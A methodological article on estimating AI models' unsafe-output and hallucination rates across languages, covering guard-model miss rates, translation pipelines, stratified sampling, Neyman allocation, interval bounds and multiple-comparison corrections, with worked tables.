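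OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) comes closer to a real-world rate. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy.

Because the sample reflects how people use ChatGPT, such a forecast suits a question about ChatGPT as a whole. But we can learn almost nothing from it about languages with few users. If 0.2% of replies were in Swahili, and those replies broke the policy 20 times as often as others, they would raise the overall rate by less than 4%.

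False alarms distort such low rates even more than they distort benchmark rates. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce 10 reported violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, covered in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). Rates for an older version may not hold for a newer one. For example, the rate rose from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1.

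### What an average hides

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, showed how misleading an average can be. They took the 2023 XSafety results for ten languages and added each model's score in its worst language. Higher scores are safer:

| Model | English | Average | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
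| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

Vicuna, an open model, was safer than PaLM-2 in English, yet more than 80% of its Bengali answers were unsafe. ChatGPT was the safest on average, but PaLM-2 was the safest when each model is judged by its worst language. Llama-2 was not scored in Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages, so its average and its worst score may both look better than they should.

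All four models are obsolete, but averages can be just as misleading for later models. Llama-3.1-70B's unsafe-output rates average 25% across the six languages listed earlier, but they range from 4.0% in Spanish to 49.5% in Telugu.

The worst score is also flawed, because chance exaggerates it. If a model's true unsafe-output rate is 5% in each of ten languages and a test uses 100 prompts per language, there is a 48% chance that at least one language will show a rate of 9% or more. Sabadin and colleagues likewise warn that when the true rates are equal, the measured gap between the best- and worst-served languages is too large on average. A developer can check a bad result by retesting that language with new prompts.

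Many languages have no result to check. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, published between 2020 and 2024, and discarded the 28% that weren't about the safety of language models. Of the remaining papers from 2020, six studied only English and one covered other languages. By 2024, 118 studied only English and 35 covered other languages.

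The survey describes this as a widening gap, and the difference in the number of papers did grow. But the share of papers that were English-only fell from 86% in 2020, a figure based on only seven papers, to 77%. The survey found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it probably missed papers on topics such as hate speech whose abstracts used neither word.

Chinese was the second most studied language after English, with about a tenth as many papers. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered around 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language they studied, so an unsafe-output rate reported without a language is probably for English.

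Yong, Ermis and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

### Filters can widen a gap or reverse it

Even an accurate rate for a model in Bengali isn't the rate for a product built on it. Suppose a guard model screens the answers and works less well outside English:

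| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that draw an unsafe answer from the model | 2% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers that the guard misses | 10% | 40% |
| **Requests for which an unsafe answer reaches the user** | **0.2%** | **2.4%** |

The guard lowers the unsafe-output rate in both languages. The ratio between the two rates grows from threefold to twelvefold, but the difference shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.2. The gap could therefore be correctly described as wider or narrower, so it is better to give the rate for each language.

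A guard can also change which language has the higher unsafe-output rate. With the same miss rates, Grok's rates of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali would become 2.2% and 4.9%.

The multiplication is exact if the miss rates come from this model's own unsafe answers. If they come from tests on other harmful text, the calculation assumes that the guard is no more likely to miss this model's unsafe answers than that other text. That may be too optimistic, because a request in slang or a regional dialect could confuse both the model and the guard. If the guard missed 70% of this model's unsafe answers in the other language instead of 40%, the rate would be 4.2%, or 21 times the English rate.

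If a second guard had the same miss rates as the first and failed independently of it, the gap would widen again. The product's rates would be 0.02% and 0.96%, a 48-fold difference.

Guards also block some harmless messages. If a model declines 2% of harmless requests in a language and its guard blocks 8% of the rest, users see an over-refusal rate of almost 10%, but an analyst who tested only the model would report 2%.

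Web search can have a similar effect on factual errors. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers when it searches the web and 25% when it doesn't, in both English and Spanish. If it searches for 90% of English questions but only half of Spanish ones, its hallucination rate will be 7% in English and 15% in Spanish. A similar problem may have affected the ISD's Spanish answers and the ADL's Persian ones.

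Anthropic tested harmful requests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring of conversations. OpenAI also switched off its system-level safeguards for these tests. This is sensible for judging a model, but a published rate may be higher than the rate for the developer's own chatbot. It may also be wrong for another company's product, which has a different system prompt and perhaps different safeguards.

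### How well do guard models work outside English?

A miss rate of 40% is plausible. In the government institutes' joint test, the judge model, which did much the same job as a guard, missed 49% of one model's unacceptable Japanese answers and 63% of the other's.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in 11 languages. They used messages with similar wording but different meanings. For example, one message uses the word "queer" in an insult, and another uses it in a sentence about fighting for queer rights. They measured how well each system ranked the hateful messages above the harmless ones, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers.

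In 51 of the 55 combinations of guard and language, the guard did reliably worse than the native speakers. The more capable guards did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so they widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. The weakness in Latin-letter Hindi matters for any product with Indian users.

These results show that a guard can nominally support a language yet fail to distinguish an insult from a harmless remark in it. The tests used hate speech and messages that were deliberately hard to tell apart, so the results don't measure how often a guard would miss an Arabic answer about making a weapon.

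One system wrongly flagged more harmless messages, and missed more harmful ones, in the same language than in any other. Sabadin and colleagues also found that reporting only false alarms can make a system's worst language look like the one it treats most fairly. For example, a system that never flagged anything in Arabic would have no false alarms there but would give Arabic speakers no protection.

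Developers of guard models advertise wide coverage. Sabadin and colleagues report that PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, and that much of the multilingual training data for such guards is machine-translated from English. Translated data may lack the insults and slang that people use in a particular language.

A multilingual test of a guard model may not measure how well it screens text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results in 14 languages for an open guard model, but they come from a general-knowledge exam, which the report acknowledges doesn't directly test how well the model classifies content. Before relying on a guard in Hindi, a developer needs to know its sensitivity and specificity on Hindi messages, ideally in both scripts.

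### Translating prompts into English first

A product could translate every prompt into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. The English rate would then be much more relevant. This approach would lower the unsafe-output rate for some models and raise it for others. With perfect translation, Llama-3.1-8B's rate for Bengali users would fall from 54% to about 6%, but Grok's would rise from 12.3% to about 22%.

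Qin and colleagues' experiment is indirect evidence that giving a model a request in English can make it safer. Llama-3-8B failed far less often in Swahili after learning from a copy of itself that was given each request in English as well as the original language. Because the copy had both versions, a bad translation mattered less than it would in a product that gave the model only the English.

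If a harmful request is mistranslated, like the Bengali one about hot-wiring a car, the model might give a harmless but useless answer. A translation error that makes an innocent question sound dangerous could cause an unnecessary refusal. Such errors are probably most common in the languages where developers most need the help.

Translation can also reduce factual accuracy, as it did for Gemini 3.5 Flash on Romanou and colleagues' questions about local facts. It can interfere with finding information too, since the small open models Ki and colleagues tested were worse at using a non-English article when the question was in English. Translating the answer back into the user's language can also introduce a false statement.

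A developer could instead translate only the copy of the conversation that the guard reads. The model would still receive the original question and could use what it had learned in the user's language. In the example above, if translation lowered the guard's miss rate in the other language from 40% to 15%, the rate of unsafe answers reaching users would fall from 2.4% to 0.9%. The benefit would depend on the guard, the language and the translator, so the developer would need to test all three together.

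### Testing the finished product

The most reliable option is to send prompts in each language to the finished product, with its system prompt, web search and filters in place, and have speakers of that language label the answers. This measures the combined effect of these layers, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that they fail independently.

It also helps to record the model's answers before filtering. If a filter blocks 58 of 60 unsafe answers in Swahili, a test of the finished product will show only two failures. The product depends on the filter to block the other 58, and some of those could reach users if the developer replaced the filter with one that works less well in Swahili.

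A small test can catch the worst problems. With 100 labelled answers, a true unsafe-output rate of 54% would usually produce a measured rate between 44% and 64%, far above an English rate of 6%. But 100 answers are far too few to tell a rate of 2% from one of 4%.

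## How should a failure-rate estimate be divided by language?

An analyst should measure the failure rate separately in each language, then average the rates, weighting each by the language's share of real use. This is called a stratified estimate, and each language's prompts form a stratum. The analyst should report the separate rates as well as the overall one, because a language with 5% of the traffic can account for more than a quarter of the failures.

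The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the groups by language and, where it matters, by script, language mixing and task.
2. Estimate each group's share of real use.
3. Draw a random sample of prompts from each group and run them through the finished product.
4. Have speakers of the language label the answers, or label enough of them to test a judge model.
5. If a judge supplied the labels, correct each group's rate for the judge's errors in that language.
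6. Combine the rates using the shares.
7. Report each group's rate with an interval and a sample size.

Many analysts skip the correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on raw judge scores as the status quo and warns against it.

### Choosing the groups

A good grouping separates prompts that probably have different failure rates. Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters should be separate groups, since some models handle one much better than the other. Hinglish should also have its own group if many users write it.

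Dividing the estimate by task matters when speakers of different languages use the product for different things. Suppose a model hallucinates in 1% of its answers about schoolwork and 4% of its answers about health, in both English and Swahili. If 90% of the English questions and 50% of the Swahili ones are about schoolwork, and the rest are about health, the overall hallucination rate is 1.3% in English and 2.5% in Swahili. The Swahili rate is almost twice as high only because a larger share of the Swahili questions are about health.

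What people use chatbots for varies by country. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. Users in poorer countries were more likely to use it mainly for schoolwork, and users in richer countries were more likely to use it mainly for leisure.

Splitting too finely leaves too few labels in each group. Twenty languages, two scripts and five tasks make 200 groups, so 3,000 labels would give each group only 15. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped exam questions by how uncertain a smaller model was about them, and got more accurate estimates with five groups than with two, three or eight. One group per language is a reasonable default, with further splits only for large languages or where problems are suspected.

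### How much of the traffic is in each language?

The analyst needs each language's share of whatever the rate is divided by, and the product's own logs are the best source for it. For a hallucination rate per answer, this is the language's share of answers. For an unsafe-output rate, it is the language's share of harmful requests, which could be quite different from its share of all messages.

A new product has no logs, and published data are a poor substitute because they describe very different groups of users:

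- *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people try out and compare models.
- *Search Arena* (2025) collected prompts from people comparing models that search the web.
- Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared publicly.
- *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) covers prompts that developers wrote into their software.

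| Source | English | Next most common languages |
|---|---|---|
| *Whose Facts Count?* | 76.3% | Chinese 1.8%, Spanish 1.7% |
| *Search Arena* | 58.3% | Russian 11.8%, Chinese 7.0% |
| Yan and colleagues | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0%, all others under 3% |
| *Prompts in the Wild* | 84.7% | Chinese, Korean, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, each above 1% |

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users on individual plans mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. By contrast, Arabic appeared only once in the 600 LMSYS conversations. OpenAI's figure counts each user once, however many messages they send, so it doesn't give the share of messages in each language. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it's a weak guide for a business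 product.

A user's country is a poor guide to the language they use with a model. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), only 60.7% of 37,845 conversations from Australia were in English, and the rest were in 64 other languages. The languages people speak at home can also be a poor guide. Daepp and Slaughter found that Copilot users in Asia and Africa relied on English more than the population's knowledge of English would suggest, and that African languages were almost absent. If people avoid Swahili because the model is bad at it, improving the model's Swahili could increase that language's share of traffic.

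### When software misidentifies the language

To get each language's share from logs, an analyst usually runs software that identifies the language of each message. This software is less reliable on real messages than its published scores suggest. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight such tools in *CommonLID* using F1 scores, which combine the share of a language's texts that a tool finds with the share of its labels for that language that are right. GlotLID, the strongest tool overall, scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on web text. A large language model did no better on African languages, where GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6.

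Several common features of chat messages cause trouble:

- **Unusual script.** Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, converted Russian, Bulgarian and other Cyrillic text into Latin letters. Three of the four tools they tested scored zero.
- **Closely related languages.** For sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Galician, GlotLID chose Portuguese 97% of the time.
- **Mixed languages.** Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, checked whether tools' top two guesses included both languages in a mixed sentence. For English and Hindi, the best tool managed this 0.44% of the time.
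- **Short messages.** Tools have little to go on in a message such as "ok asante" ("ok thanks" in Swahili). *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) reports that adding single words to a tool's training data raised its F1 by 14 points on texts of 6 to 10 characters.

These errors distort the rate for a language more than the overall rate. Suppose a product gives 80,000 answers in English, 1% of which contain hallucinations, and 5,000 in Swahili, 8% of which do. The software labels 800 of the English answers as Swahili and 500 of the Swahili answers as English. The group labeled Swahili now has 5,300 answers and a hallucination rate of 6.9% instead of 8%.

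The overall rate is still right on average if the analyst samples at random from each group and weights each group's rate by the group's size. Every message is still in exactly one group, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any division into groups. This no longer holds if the Swahili rate comes from a separate test set, because the analyst would then apply a rate measured only on Swahili messages to a group that is partly English.

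Human labellers can record the actual language of each message they read. The analyst can then calculate the Swahili rate from all the Swahili messages in the sample, including those in the "English" group, giving each message the weight of the group it came from.

### Combining the rates

The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is:

p = Σ W_h × p_h

W_h is the share of traffic in group h, p_h is the failure rate in that group, and Σ means adding up over all groups. Here is an example in which a failure is an answer with at least one hallucination:

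| Language | Share of answers | Hallucination rate, % of answers | Share × rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 1.0% | 0.800% | 56% |
| Spanish | 15% | 1.5% | 0.225% | 16% |
| Swahili | 5% | 8.0% | 0.400% | 28% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | | **1.43%** | **100%** |

The overall rate looks close to the English one, but Swahili accounts for 28% of the failures and only 5% of the answers. Lowering the Swahili rate to the Spanish level would cut the overall rate to 1.1%.

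Mistakes in the traffic shares affect the overall rate most when the languages' rates differ widely. Each percentage point of traffic that moves from English to Swahili adds 0.07 percentage points to the overall rate. If Swahili's true share were 8% and English's 77%, the overall rate would be 1.64%.

The variance of the estimate is:

variance of p = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

Here n_h is the number of labelled answers in the group. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If a judge model supplied the labels, the variance of the corrected rate replaces p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h. The formula treats the shares as known, which is reasonable if they come from a large log and the language labels are accurate.

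Because the formula squares each language's share, languages with small shares hardly affect the overall margin of error. Swahili's share of 0.05 becomes 0.0025, so the overall rate can look precise even if the estimate for Swahili is very uncertain.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose the analyst can collect 3,000 labels. Dividing them in proportion to traffic gives 2,400 to English, 450 to Spanish and 150 to Swahili. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate for a fixed number of labels.

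Let S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), the standard deviation of a single label when a failure counts as 1 and a sound answer as 0. The variance is then the sum of (W_h × S_h)² / n_h. One extra label in a group reduces it by about (W_h × S_h)² / n_h². If an extra Swahili label reduced the variance more than an extra English one, the analyst could improve the estimate by moving a label from English to Swahili. At the best allocation no such move helps, so the reduction is the same in every group. This means that n_h must be proportional to W_h × S_h:

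n_h = n × (W_h × S_h) / Σ(W_h × S_h)

In the example, W_h × S_h is 0.0796 for English, 0.0182 for Spanish and 0.0136 for Swahili, which add up to 0.1114. English therefore gets 3,000 × 0.0796 / 0.1114, or 2,144 labels. Spanish gets 491 and Swahili 365.

If labels cost more in some languages than in others, the analyst divides each language's W_h × S_h by the square root of its cost per label. A language whose labels cost four times as much as the others' gets half as many labels, relative to the other languages, as it would if costs were equal.

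The table compares Neyman allocation with some alternatives. The last two columns are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Allocation | English | Spanish | Swahili | Margin, overall | Margin, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to traffic | 2,400 | 450 | 150 | ±0.42 | ±4.3 |
| Neyman | 2,144 | 491 | 365 | ±0.40 | ±2.8 |
| At least 600 per language | 1,800 | 600 | 600 | ±0.41 | ±2.2 |
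| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.51 | ±1.7 |
| Same margin in every language | 302 | 451 | 2,247 | ±0.92 | ±1.1 |

Neyman allocation gives Swahili more labels than its share of traffic would, but only because this improves the overall estimate. A language with 0.1% of the traffic and a 50% failure rate would get only about 13 of the 3,000 labels. Using the allocation that is best for the weakest language instead more than doubles the overall margin of error.

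A minimum number of labels per language is the better compromise. Guaranteeing 600 labels for each language adds only 0.01 points to the overall margin under Neyman allocation but narrows the Swahili margin from 2.8 to 2.2 points. With twenty languages, a minimum of 600 would take 12,000 labels, so the analyst would need a bigger budget or a lower minimum.

Neyman allocation has limited benefits even for estimating the overall rate. In the example, proportional allocation would need about 340 more labels to match it. Liu and colleagues found similarly modest gains when they grouped exam questions by difficulty. Compared with sampling without groups, proportional allocation reduced the average squared error by 9%, and Neyman allocation with perfect information reduced it by 17%.

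The formula requires the failure rates that the test is meant to measure, so analysts often estimate them first with a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses ten answers per group and estimates the rate as (x + ½) / (m + 1), where x is the number of failures in m answers. Without the extra half, a group with no failures in the pilot would have an estimated standard deviation of zero and get no more labels. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates the allocation as labels come in.

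Ten answers are too few when failures are rare. In the example, the pilots have a 34% chance of finding no failures in any of the three languages, which would leave the analyst with roughly the proportional allocation. A pilot of 100 answers per language would almost certainly reveal the problem in Swahili.

### When failures are rare

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

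p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests in Gaikwad's test, which is compatible with an unsafe-output rate of up to 3.9%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no failures.

The bound also assumes that the labels catch every failure. If a judge catches only half, as happened with one model's Japanese answers in the government institutes' joint test, the bound for 75 answers labeled clean doubles to 7.8%.

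A product that meets the limit can still easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 answers without a failure. The analyst can allow one failure by planning for about 4,700 answers, or two by planning for about 6,300. The analyst has to make this choice before the test, because adding answers after each failure until the result looks acceptable would make the bound too low.

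The usual margin of error breaks down with so few failures. With none, it is zero, as though the analyst knew the rate exactly. The Wilson interval, which Gaikwad used, avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. For the five unsafe answers to 75 Tagalog requests, the interval runs from 2.9% to 14.7%.

### Comparing languages on the same prompts

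When the same prompts are tested in two languages, only the prompts that fail in one language but not the other show which language has the higher failure rate. If the true rates are equal, each of these prompts is as likely to have failed in one language as in the other. The exact McNemar test therefore treats them as fair coin tosses and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

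The earlier p-values for Gaikwad's test come from this calculation. Five prompts failed only in Tagalog and none only in English, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06. The eight that failed only in Swahili give 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.008. When all the differences go one way, there must be at least six for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Usually some prompts fail in both languages and some only in English. Here is an invented result for 500 parallel prompts:

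| | Sound in Swahili | Failure in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound in English** | 475 | 15 |
| **Failure in English** | 5 | 5 |

The failure rate is 2% in English and 4% in Swahili. The McNemar test compares the 15 with the 5 and gives a p-value of 0.04. The variance of the difference is:

[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n²

With b = 15, c = 5 and n = 500, the difference is 2 points, give or take 1.7. Treating the answers as 1,000 unrelated results would widen the margin to 2.1 points, and the difference would no longer be significant.

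*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. This cautious rule would miss the gap here, because the separate Wilson intervals for English (1.1% to 3.6%) and Swahili (2.6% to 6.1%) overlap.

A paired test doesn't give the failure rate for real Swahili users, so the analyst still needs a random sample of their prompts.

### Languages with little data or none

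Some languages will have only a handful of labelled answers. Partial pooling combines a language's own result with the average for comparable languages. A simple version is:

pooled estimate = (x + k × m) / (n + k)

Here x is the number of failures in the language's n labelled answers, m is the average failure rate in comparable languages, and k is the number of answers that the average counts for. Suppose m is 3% and k is 50. A language with 2 failures in 20 answers has a raw rate of 10% and a pooled estimate of 5%. A language with 50 failures in 500 answers has the same raw rate but a pooled estimate of 9.4%, because its own answers carry much more weight than the average.

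The more the true rates differ between languages, the smaller k should be. A k of 50 suits languages whose true rates typically lie about 2.4 percentage points from a 3% average.

Medical statisticians use pooling for subgroups of patients in clinical trials, where they also have few data and many comparisons. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which it substantially reduced the average squared error across subgroups. But a lower average error can come with a larger error for an unusual group. The table shows the typical error for two languages with 20 labelled answers each:

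| True failure rate | Typical error, raw rate | Typical error, pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 8.9 points | 12.4 points |

Pooling halves the error for the language near the average but increases it for the language far from the average. The second language's estimated failure rate would average 7.9%, far below its true rate. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling is most likely to make a group's estimate worse when the group lies far from the average or when its own estimate is already precise.

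An analyst who pools languages should therefore also report the raw rate, and should pool Hausa with Yoruba and Swahili rather than with French and German. Hausa's failure rate could still differ from those of Yoruba and Swahili.

For a language with no labelled answers, the formula returns the average, 3%, which is only an assumption. A safer approach is to calculate the overall rate twice, once as if the untested answers never failed and once as if they always did. If 2% of traffic is in untested languages and the failure rate in the rest is 1.43%, the overall rate lies between 1.4% and 3.4%, before accounting for sampling error.

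The upper figure is very pessimistic, but a small test can lower it. If 60 labelled answers in that language contain no failures, its failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

### Repeated runs and many comparisons

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often run each prompt several times. Ten runs of 100 prompts aren't worth 1,000 separate prompts, though, because a prompt that fails once will probably fail again. The equivalent number of independent answers is:

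(prompts × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5, ten runs of each of 100 prompts give about as much information as 182 independent answers. The same number of labels usually gives a more precise estimate when spent on new prompts than on repeated runs.

Repeated runs are more useful if the analyst wants to know only how the model does on these 100 prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents, and shows that the two need different calculations of uncertainty. Accuracy on the wider range is usually what matters for a product. The simplest correct method is to average the runs for each prompt, then treat each prompt as one observation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey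 and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that also estimates each question's difficulty.

When an analyst tests many languages, some may look worse than English by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Daepp and Slaughter used for their comparisons, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

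Gaikwad's five comparisons with English show the difference:

| Language | Paired p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant by Benjamini–Hochberg? | Significant by Bonferroni (0.01)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.008 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Swahili | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Hindi | 0.016 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| Yoruba | 0.016 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| Tagalog | 0.06 | 0.05 | No | No |

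The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the average share of false alarms among the flagged languages below 5%, which suits a first screening. Tagalog can't be assumed safe either, since its unsafe-output rate could be as high as 14.7%.

### After a model update

A new model version, system prompt, filter or search tool requires new failure-rate estimates in every language. Running the old prompts through both the old and new systems allows a paired comparison, which can detect a change with fewer labels than two separate samples. The analyst should also draw fresh prompts from recent traffic, in case the developer has tuned the new system on the old prompts.

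The overall rate can change even if the model doesn't. If Swahili's share in the example grew from 5% to 15% and English's fell to 70%, the overall rate would rise from 1.43% to 2.13%. Recalculating it requires only up-to-date shares, not new labels, as long as the new Swahili users ask similar questions.

### What to report

The table below shows the worked example with at least 600 labels per language. A real report should also give the model version, the test date, the source of the prompts, and which filters and search tools were on.

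Dividing all the failures by all the labels would give the wrong overall rate, here 75 / 3,000, or 2.5%, because Swahili makes up a fifth of the labels but only a twentieth of the traffic. A supported but untested language keeps its own row, like Hausa, which has no users yet in this example.

| Language | Share of answers | Answers labelled | Answers with a hallucination | Hallucination rate, % of answers (95% interval) | Who labelled the answers |
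|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 1,800 | 18 | 1.0% (0.6–1.6%) | Three English speakers |
| Spanish | 15% | 600 | 9 | 1.5% (0.8–2.8%) | Two Spanish speakers |
| Swahili | 5% | 600 | 48 | 8.0% (6.1–10.4%) | Two Swahili speakers |
| Hausa | 0% | 0 | – | Not tested | – |
| **Overall, weighted by traffic** | **100%** | **3,000** | **75** | **1.4% (1.0–1.8%)** | |
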